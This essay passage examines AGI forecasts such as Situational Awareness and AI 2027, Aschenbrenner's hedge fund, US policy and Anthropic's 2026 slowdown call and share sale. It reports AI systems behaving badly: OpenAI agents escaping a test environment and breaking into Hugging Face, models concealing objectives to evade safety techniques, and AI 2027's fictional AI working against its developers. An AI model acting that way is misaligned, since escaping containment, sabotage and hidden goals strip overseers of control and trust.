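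The best support Situational Awareness gave for its forecasts was that earlier forecasters had underestimated AI progress. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do a year later on a set of hard problems from school maths competitions, and the best model of June 2022 scored above the top of their range. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, within a generation or two. When he wrote in June 2024, the best model scored about 60 per cent and specialists about 80. OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent that December.

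*Situational Awareness* argued that once models could do AI research, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he based the essay on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

### The Project

In *IV. The Project*, the essay's chapter on government, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks no start-up can keep its models safe from Chinese spies, and that nobody should want a company's chief executive to command a decisive weapon. He also expects hard decisions about safety to come weekly, in conditions more like a war than a regulatory process. He expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the Pentagon, rather than be nationalised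 outright, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

Situational Awareness uses the Covid pandemic as its model for how Washington could change its mind about AI. In late February 2020 officials were still dismissing the danger, and within weeks Congress had approved trillions of dollars. The essay predicts that a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in a laboratory, will change minds just as fast.

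In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will step in to run AGI development through "the Project", and he says this claim is "not normative, but descriptive". The same chapter calls the Project the only sane option, so the distinction matters less than he suggests. Readers who accept that the government will step in whatever anyone does also have little reason to argue about whether it should.

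Aschenbrenner's favourite historical parallel, the atomic bomb, shows how a forecast can change decisions. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the bomb, feared that Germany would build one, and drafted the letter that Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939. Szilard's forecast helped to bring about the American project, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. But the warning alone achieved little. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 at first, and that the full programme began in December 1941, months after the British government had concluded that a bomb was inevitable.

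An article in Lawfare objects that if AGI is three years away, governments can justify almost anything to get there first, including taking over laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers. If it is a decade away, researchers have ten more years to work on safety and diplomats have ten years to build trust. Officials who acted on a date that was wrong by a few years could therefore do a lot of damage.

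### A fund built on the forecast

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that Aschenbrenner was already running an investment firm focused on AGI when the essay appeared. He named his hedge fund after the essay, and its early backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, whom Meta later hired. The essay said that "barely anyone is pricing all this in", a claim that is useful to a fund manager.

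The fund had $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025). It peaked at $45 billion in 2026, when it had eight employees, four of whom worked on investments. Aschenbrenner had borrowed heavily to buy more shares. An investor who borrows a dollar for every dollar of their own loses two-thirds of their money when the shares fall by a third, and banks then demand cash or force a sale. In July 2026 AI shares fell, the banks demanded cash, and the fund lost about 67 per cent in a month, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. The investment firm Citadel bought most or all of the fund's listed shares at a discount.

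Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the loss after fees, which still left the fund up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. Results depended on when people invested. An investor with $100 in the fund at the start of January had about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. Someone who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 at the end of September. Days before the collapse, Aschenbrenner was announcing his 439 per cent gain and asking for new money.

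The fund was down to about $10 billion after July and began trading listed shares again in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists its holdings on 30 September. The largest was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. The fund also held smaller positions in the data-centre and bitcoin-mining firms Cleanspark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi. SharonAI's shares fell 58 per cent in October and another 11 per cent in November. If the fund sold none of its shares, the stake was worth about $165 million by the end of November. The holdings disclosed in the filing totalled $1.58 billion. The filing leaves out private investments and shares listed only abroad, and it came before the stock-market listing of Anthropic, which had been the fund's largest private investment.

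The losses did not change Aschenbrenner's mind. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) summarises his 24 November letter to investors, in which he predicts that 2027 will bring roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace, and that the leading laboratories' combined revenue will pass $1 trillion a year by the end of that year. According to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026), he expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028" and favours Anthropic over Nvidia.

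His persistence is fairly good evidence that he believes the forecast. The July losses are weak evidence about whether it is right, since Global Crossing failed even though its forecast was sound. The fund probably had little direct effect on the build-out. The listed shares it held were worth about $16 billion before the fall, according to CTech, or 2 per cent of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Most of that money went to previous shareholders, since a company receives cash only when it sells new shares. Small firms such as SharonAI may have gained more, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money for chips.

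### AI 2027

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. He then founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In early 2026 its AI tools let it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than people could alone. By January 2027 they have tripled the pace, and in February China steals the model responsible. In March the company has a program that writes software better than any human engineer, and by September one that makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that this program is working against them. A committee of company executives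 and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with China about two months behind.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the oversight committee continues development for fear of losing the lead, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, it goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, keeps control and makes a deal with China, although a handful of people end up with enormous power. AI 2027 states that it aims for accuracy and does not recommend the second ending. It was meant to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures", and it offered prizes for rival scenarios. So the first ending was a forecast meant to help prevent the outcome it describes.

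Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, then throwing the draft out and beginning again until the result seemed plausible. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Kokotajlo had tried the method once before, in 2021, when he wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 that anticipated the spread of chatbots and American limits on chip exports.

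Separate papers supported the dates. One method extended the trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, and allowed for each doubling to take less time than the one before. The table shows how much this assumption matters, starting from one-hour tasks and a first doubling that takes five months.

| Task length to reach | Doublings | If every doubling takes 5 months | If each takes a tenth less than the last |
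|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours (about three weeks' work) | 7 | 35 months | 26 months |
| 1,024 hours (about six months' work) | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 1 million hours (about 500 years' work) | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |

In the last column, even infinitely many doublings take only 50 months. A critic writing as "titotal" pointed out in June 2025 that such a curve gives nearly the same date however capable the models are at the start. The assumption is defensible, because a machine as flexible as a person could presumably keep working on a task of any length. But it makes the forecast depend mostly on a guess about the curve's shape and little on the data. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and revised the model.

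The AI 2027 team has changed its dates since publishing the scenario. The year in the title was roughly the one they thought most likely. Their medians were later, because the arrival could come much later than that year but not much earlier. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". That December, the team's new model forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. That spring, after seeing new coding agents, they moved their dates earlier.

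### Who in Washington acted on them

The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* is Vice-President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee in the scenario's worse ending reasons the same way. Vance presumably held that view of China before reading the scenario, so while the interview is good evidence that it reached the top of the government, it is weak evidence that it changed anything there.

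Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* online in September 2024, when she held no office. Two months later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first among its recommendations. The wording and timing fit Aschenbrenner's essay closely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how such a programme might work, links to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay in its notes. The paper also describes a risk that a project built with today's parts could bring Chinese sabotage into its own data centres.

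None of this shows that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner. They had held a hearing on AI and other new technologies in February 2024, before he wrote *Situational Awareness*. The comparison was also already common, and Altman had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015. Congress has not created the programme.

Officials still described AI as a race. The Department of Energy called it "the next Manhattan Project" in May 2025, and the White House named its July plan for AI "Winning the Race". In November 2025 President Trump compared his Genesis Mission, which connects government laboratories' data and supercomputers to AI, to the Manhattan Project. But it is a programme for using AI in science, and it left the companies building AGI independent. American officials had also treated AI as a race for years. In 2021 a commission led by the former Google chief executive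 Eric Schmidt urged the country to win the AI contest with China, and in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT, the government imposed the first broad limits on selling AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, which would have alarmed Washington even if nobody had written about AGI, just as competition from Japan had caused fear in the 1980s on less evidence.

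Larger claims for Aschenbrenner's influence mostly lack this kind of support. Goldman credits him with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C.", and Fortune (2025) calls belief in AGI's timing one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy. Fortune's claim is plausible for the laboratories, whose founders acted on such beliefs. Aschenbrenner's own documented effects are his fund, a large readership and a phrase that officials were already using.

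### The forecasts against events

| Forecast | Where things stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Four companies planned $720–740 billion of capital spending, not all of it for AI |
| *Situational Awareness*: a gigawatt training cluster around 2026 | Meta had trained a model at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus site |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 | Nvidia passed this by selling chips; Anthropic's latest quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year |
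| *Situational Awareness*: a government project under way between late 2026 and 2028 | The leading laboratories were still separate private companies |
| *AI 2027*: AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027 | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its leading AI efforts under state control in mid-2026 | Chinese laboratories were still competing companies |

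METR's figure, which 晓静 relays from Aschenbrenner's letter, is for October 2026 and covers performance on well-specified tasks. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. The figure suggests that AI research was speeding up somewhat later than *AI 2027* had it, and far sooner than most people expected in 2025, though it doesn't measure quite the same quantity as the scenario. According to internal company figures in the letter, AI agents at Anthropic worked 19 hours for each hour a researcher worked, and OpenAI had about eight agent workdays for each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025.

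Both forecasts have done better on technology and money than on politics. The government AGI project predicted in Situational Awareness may still happen, since its window runs to 2028, but the prediction depends on a sudden change in political mood that nobody can extrapolate from past trends. The merger of Chinese AI companies in AI 2027 depends on a similar change.

### Sales talk, fiction or a fair forecast

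Researchers who study this kind of writing mostly ask how it serves the people who write it. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and finds the same four moves in both. Both writers deny being prophets but make prophecies anyway, and both present AGI as the next step in history, so that other futures hardly come up. They also concede real risks within an optimistic story, and make the companies building AGI seem indispensable without treating them as businesses. Because the two are rivals with reason to sound different, Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from the position they share.

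Two essays are a small sample for that conclusion, and Barkett acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressure may explain some of the likeness. It would help to know whether drug-company executives write the same way. The first move is also hard to avoid, because an author who sounds certain is prophesying and Barkett reads hedging as covert prophecy. Barkett's method examines only the texts, so it can't show that either essay persuaded anyone.

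*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues more broadly that ordinary hype fails when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check the promise and it can attract investment for much longer. The paper counts nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI is, when it will arrive, what it will be worth and whether it will kill us. Venture capitalists benefit because they make money by betting on things that do not exist yet.

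The idea of deep hype describes much of the talk about AGI, but it fits these two forecasts poorly. Both give dates, which makes them easy to check. Events have already fallen behind the timeline in *AI 2027* once, an embarrassment that a vaguer scenario would have avoided. Belsunces Gonçalves also links deep hype to a wish to keep democratic governments out of technology, while Aschenbrenner wants the US government to run the most important laboratory in the world.

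The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that AGI had become central to AI companies' sales pitch to investors, who keep funding chips and data centres because the goal always seems close. It also argued that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that people already use, and that those most afraid of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, partly by encouraging the idea of an arms race with China. To support its doubts about AGI, the institute cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. Its argument about investors fits start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence well, since that company raised money without a product. Its argument about the arms race is less convincing, because the export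 controls it mentions began before most officials had heard of AGI.

The forecasters answer that a claim isn't hype if its author believes it and it turns out roughly right. Kokotajlo put his own money at risk to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, and his group has published its errors. Anyone who sincerely thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years has a strong reason to say so, since otherwise only the companies would know. On the evidence of 2026, the forecasters were closer to the truth than the people who called such dates absurd. Aschenbrenner's case is weaker on one point, because he stood to gain financially if his readers believed him.

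Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by announcing that AGI was near. He says they gave the companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute in early 2026, when Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that the hype helped to make Hegseth so aggressive.

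Marcus offers no statement by Hegseth or any other official to back this up, and a defence secretary who finds a tool useful may simply resent a supplier who sets conditions. He also relies on the claim that the short timelines were badly wrong. In summer 2025 he thought that dates two or three years off did not "even pass the sniff test", but models have since improved much faster than that judgement suggests. His argument about the race does not need this claim, because a correct forecast can also start a race.

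The mechanism is an old idea. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines because there was so much to gain. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AI will transform the world therefore creates pressure to build it first. But they also describe a warning that pushed officials towards caution instead. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the scientists' alarm when he proposed steps towards governing AI internationally.

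## The 2026 call to slow AI development and Anthropic's share sale

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, which could cost them money. The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had not promised to change anything. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his request. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had sent American regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors. Some critics concluded that Amodei's warning was an advertisement.

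### From a resignation to an accord

People at the AI labs had been asking for a slower pace all summer. Anthropic had made an earlier call in June, according to the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which draws on AFP and Reuters. Then OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it.

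On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He began at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

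Other researchers had left with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

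Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Polls had shown majorities against new data centres since the spring, and 77 per cent of people in one survey worried about electricity prices, so many of Coxon's readers already disliked the industry. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't indicate whether he was right.

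On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about the summer, which had made progress drastically faster. He feared that this process, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

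Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of cooperation raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whatever anyone else did. It made no such promise about limiting its pace, and Amodei said pacing did not mean halting model training. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

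Altman and Musk endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. President Trump rejected a slowdown. On Sunday he told reporters that "very negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would not happen, and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. On Monday he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and told an AI conference that the fear of robots taking over was a hoax, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Sunil's *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (2026).

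On 29 September Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg appeared with Trump at the White House after a meeting on AI. The same day, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns Musk's xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. However, safety teams and auditors do not limit how fast a company improves its models.

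The September warnings probably affected the timing of the accord, since Trump had called the danger a hoax only two weeks earlier. But the government had already set up a voluntary security review for new models in early August, so a similar agreement might have come anyway.

### Share prices on 14 September

Monday 14 September was the first trading day after the essay. The table combines New York closing prices from The News International with morning prices from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The day's lows in Asia come from ifeng's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026), which took them from Reuters. The table also includes figures that Sunil took from CNBC.

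| Company | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (OpenAI investor) | −10%, after −13.2% at the lowest | Tokyo trading |
| Kioxia (memory chips) | −9.8% | Day's low |
| Infineon (chips) | More than −7% | Early trading |
| SK Hynix (memory chips) | More than −6% | Close |
| ASML (lithography machines) | −6% | End-of-day report |
| Micron (memory chips) | About −5%, after about −7% | Close |
| Samsung (memory chips) | More than −4% | Close |
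| AMD (processors) | −4%, after −5% to −6% | Close |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −3.3% | Close |
| Amazon | About −1.6% | Morning |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | −1.2% | End-of-day report |
| Meta | About +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Morning |

SoftBank's shares fell furthest, but investors had a separate reason to sell them. According to ifeng, Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. Anyone who had hoped that SoftBank could soon sell part of its OpenAI stake would have valued SoftBank's shares less, whatever they thought about the pace of AI.

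Chip makers' shares fell while those of some of their largest customers rose. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown might have this effect because Nvidia earns its money from other companies' spending on data centres. If AI stops improving quickly, Microsoft and Google can stop adding capacity and keep earning money from what they have, as Amazon did when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no laboratory had announced plans to stop training models.

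Other analysts thought chip sales were safe. According to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), the research firm Bernstein said that a slowdown was not a pause and that most demand came from inference, which means running finished models for customers. The analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and other developers to use any pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and pointed out that China was not slowing down. Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

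Investors had other bad news that Monday. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 per cent, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. This news would have pushed down most shares, so it does not easily explain why Alphabet and Microsoft rose while chip makers fell. That split is therefore better evidence of the essay's effect than the falls are.

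Some of the losses reversed within hours. AMD and Micron each recovered about two percentage points from their worst levels, and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq index ended the day only 0.5 per cent lower. On 19 November the main American share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months, which put them below their 14 September level, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors were again worried about AI, but AI shares had also been through a sell-off in October, so the November lows are hard to attribute to an essay from September.

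### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's claim that AI will change every sector of the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization", electricity, semiconductors and the internet. This forecast closely matches the wording of the usual definition of transformative AI, and Anthropic made it to people deciding whether to buy its shares.

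About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 deal with risks to the business. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cites this warning alongside Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Anthropic also told investors that the damage from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

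Readers disagree about how frank this was. Nolan calls the risks perhaps the wildest any company has disclosed before selling shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and shares many of Anthropic's fears, reads the same pages as muted. He points out that the filing mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, so it isn't clear who holds the concern. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission and still sound as much as possible like a normal company.

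Both readings make sense. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that left a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers include even remote dangers and describe them drily. The mention of extinction in the risk section is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was boasting, and the dry wording is weak evidence that it was hiding its views, which Amodei had published six weeks earlier.

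#### AI that improves AI

Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research. It warned that a model with bad aims could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models. It also said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their safety.

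Mowshowitz considers this kind of self-improvement, which he calls "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That fits awkwardly with Amodei's statement in September that recursive self-improvement should be "pursued very carefully, if at all". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a limit that binds every laboratory and intends to compete hard until one exists. An investor could still fairly ask which statement describes what Anthropic will do over the next two years.

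The prospectus and the essay are consistent on the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will admit the evaluators even if other companies do not, but that it considers the other steps worthless unless the whole industry takes them. Amodei had said much the same in September.

#### Commitments to buy computing power

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. (Francis's count of $895 billion includes leases.) The commitments equal about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion. Anthropic has to keep growing fast to pay for them, which gives it a strong reason not to slow down alone. But much of the computing would serve customers who use existing models, so the commitments conflict less directly with a slowdown than they appear to.

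Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months, but Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of losses to an accounting rule that required Anthropic to record a loss on notes that convert into shares when the shares became more valuable. Cash flow in the first half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

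Buyers of the shares got very little control. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Public shareholders who dislike a decision to slow down can sell their shares, but they cannot easily reverse the decision.

### The price investors paid

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering and more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The later prices in the table are Reuters figures relayed in Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

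| When | Price per share |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, highest | $114.99 |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 |
| The following week, lowest | Below $83 |
| 30 November, early trading | $98.85 |

At its highest share price, Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion, which implies a value of at least $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Ninety pages of risks, including human extinction, clearly did not deter buyers. It is much harder to tell whether the warnings helped the sale, because the same buyers had also read that revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second.

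Some of them may not have taken the warnings seriously. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied the risk section that Anthropic's lawyers would have to write. The parody included a market worth between $23 trillion and $126 trillion, and the higher figure is the output of the entire world. Anthropic's real claim about every sector of the economy was almost as ambitious.

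### The charge that extinction talk sells AI

Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" is aimed at critics who spread an industry's boasts. In 2026 some people went further and accused AI companies of spreading fear of AI themselves because it makes their products sound powerful. Three days after Amodei's essay, Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk", and that "frontier" was a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

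Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes several versions of the charge in a reply titled *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In one, companies advertise AI's power by warning that it could kill everyone, which implies that it could also handle a customer's paperwork. In another, they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies call AI dangerous so that governments will let only a few large, well-connected firms build it.

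Alexander answers that experts without ties to the companies worry just as much. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that the companies' heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is true of Shane Legg and Sam Altman, although Altman's blog post on the danger came only three months before he proposed a laboratory to Musk.

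These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere. They don't show whether voicing it brings in money, because a claim about the future can attract investors even if its author doesn't believe it. Fear did help Anthropic raise its first money, from investors such as Jaan Tallinn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that many of the thousands of people his company recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. His account implies that a reputation for caution helps the company commercially. But those recruits were attracted by how Anthropic handles the danger, whereas any laboratory could claim that its models are powerful.

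#### Companies that play the danger down

The companies that earn the most from AI have mostly played down fears about it, which suggests that frightening people is not a good way to sell it. Zuckerberg said in 2017 that it was "pretty irresponsible" to promote doomsday scenarios about AI. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Fitzgerald found that executives at Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence on their October calls.

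Large companies may not need this kind of advertising because they can show investors customers and profits, while a start-up without a product has to persuade them with its plans. That would make the charge more plausible for 2015 or 2021 than for autumn 2026, when Anthropic had nearly $17 billion of quarterly revenue. The prospectus fits this pattern. When Anthropic most needed to impress investors, it opened with cures for diseases and economic growth, and discussed extinction only in the risk section.

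#### Staff who accuse their employer

Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as marketing. He called Anthropic irresponsible ten weeks before it sold shares. Hubinger, who stayed, said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. An advertiser would want the public to believe that the product is powerful and that its maker can control it, but both researchers denied that Anthropic could.

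Trent sees the resignation as another step in a familiar pattern. A critic could add that tolerating such staff makes a company look honest, which also helps it sell. This has some merit, but if loud warnings, muted warnings and accusations by employees all count as advertising, the charge becomes very hard to test.

Anthropic has also lost a customer because of its caution. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology because of its dispute with the Pentagon. In the prospectus Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead other customers to delay buying. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business for its principles. But it was about how people use AI and had little to do with extinction, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has lost business by talking about extinction.

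#### Rules that might favour the leaders

The charge of regulatory capture deserves more attention than the others because Anthropic wants a law. A bill it had drafted leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act. He did not think it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Anthropic can also afford outside evaluators and audits more easily than a small competitor can.

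A limit on pace could have the opposite effect by giving companies behind the leaders time to catch up, as Ives expected Meta to do. Meta released two models in the two months after the essay, though it had surely been working on them before. The effect would depend largely on whether a law covered only the most advanced laboratories or everyone who trains a large model.

#### The opposite complaint

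Other critics say Amodei understates the danger. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky and posts as So8res, describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

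Amodei (2026) had explained his dislike of such language in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling and blamed sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash against concern about AI. Trent accuses Anthropic of overstating the danger to sell its product, while Soares accuses it of understating the danger to protect its reputation. Both could be partly right about different occasions, because Amodei was blunter in his essay than in the interview or the prospectus. The prospectus does contradict the simple version of the criti-hype charge, that the company warns loudly of extinction whenever it wants money.

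Mowshowitz fairly sums up Anthropic's position when he writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives" and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

### Warnings of power and promises of restraint

Investors might value the two messages in Amodei's essay differently. He warned that AI agents could soon be capable of taking over the internet, which suggests that the technology is powerful. He also asked companies to slow down, which suggests that profits may come later, though the effect of this request depends on whether one company slows down or all of them do.

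| Message | What an investor may conclude | Laboratory's shares | Chip makers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be dangerously capable | Customers will pay more for it | Up | Up |
| Our laboratory will slow down alone | Rivals will take its customers | Down | Little change |
| Every laboratory should slow down | Nobody loses customers, and all can spend less | Little change, or up | Down |

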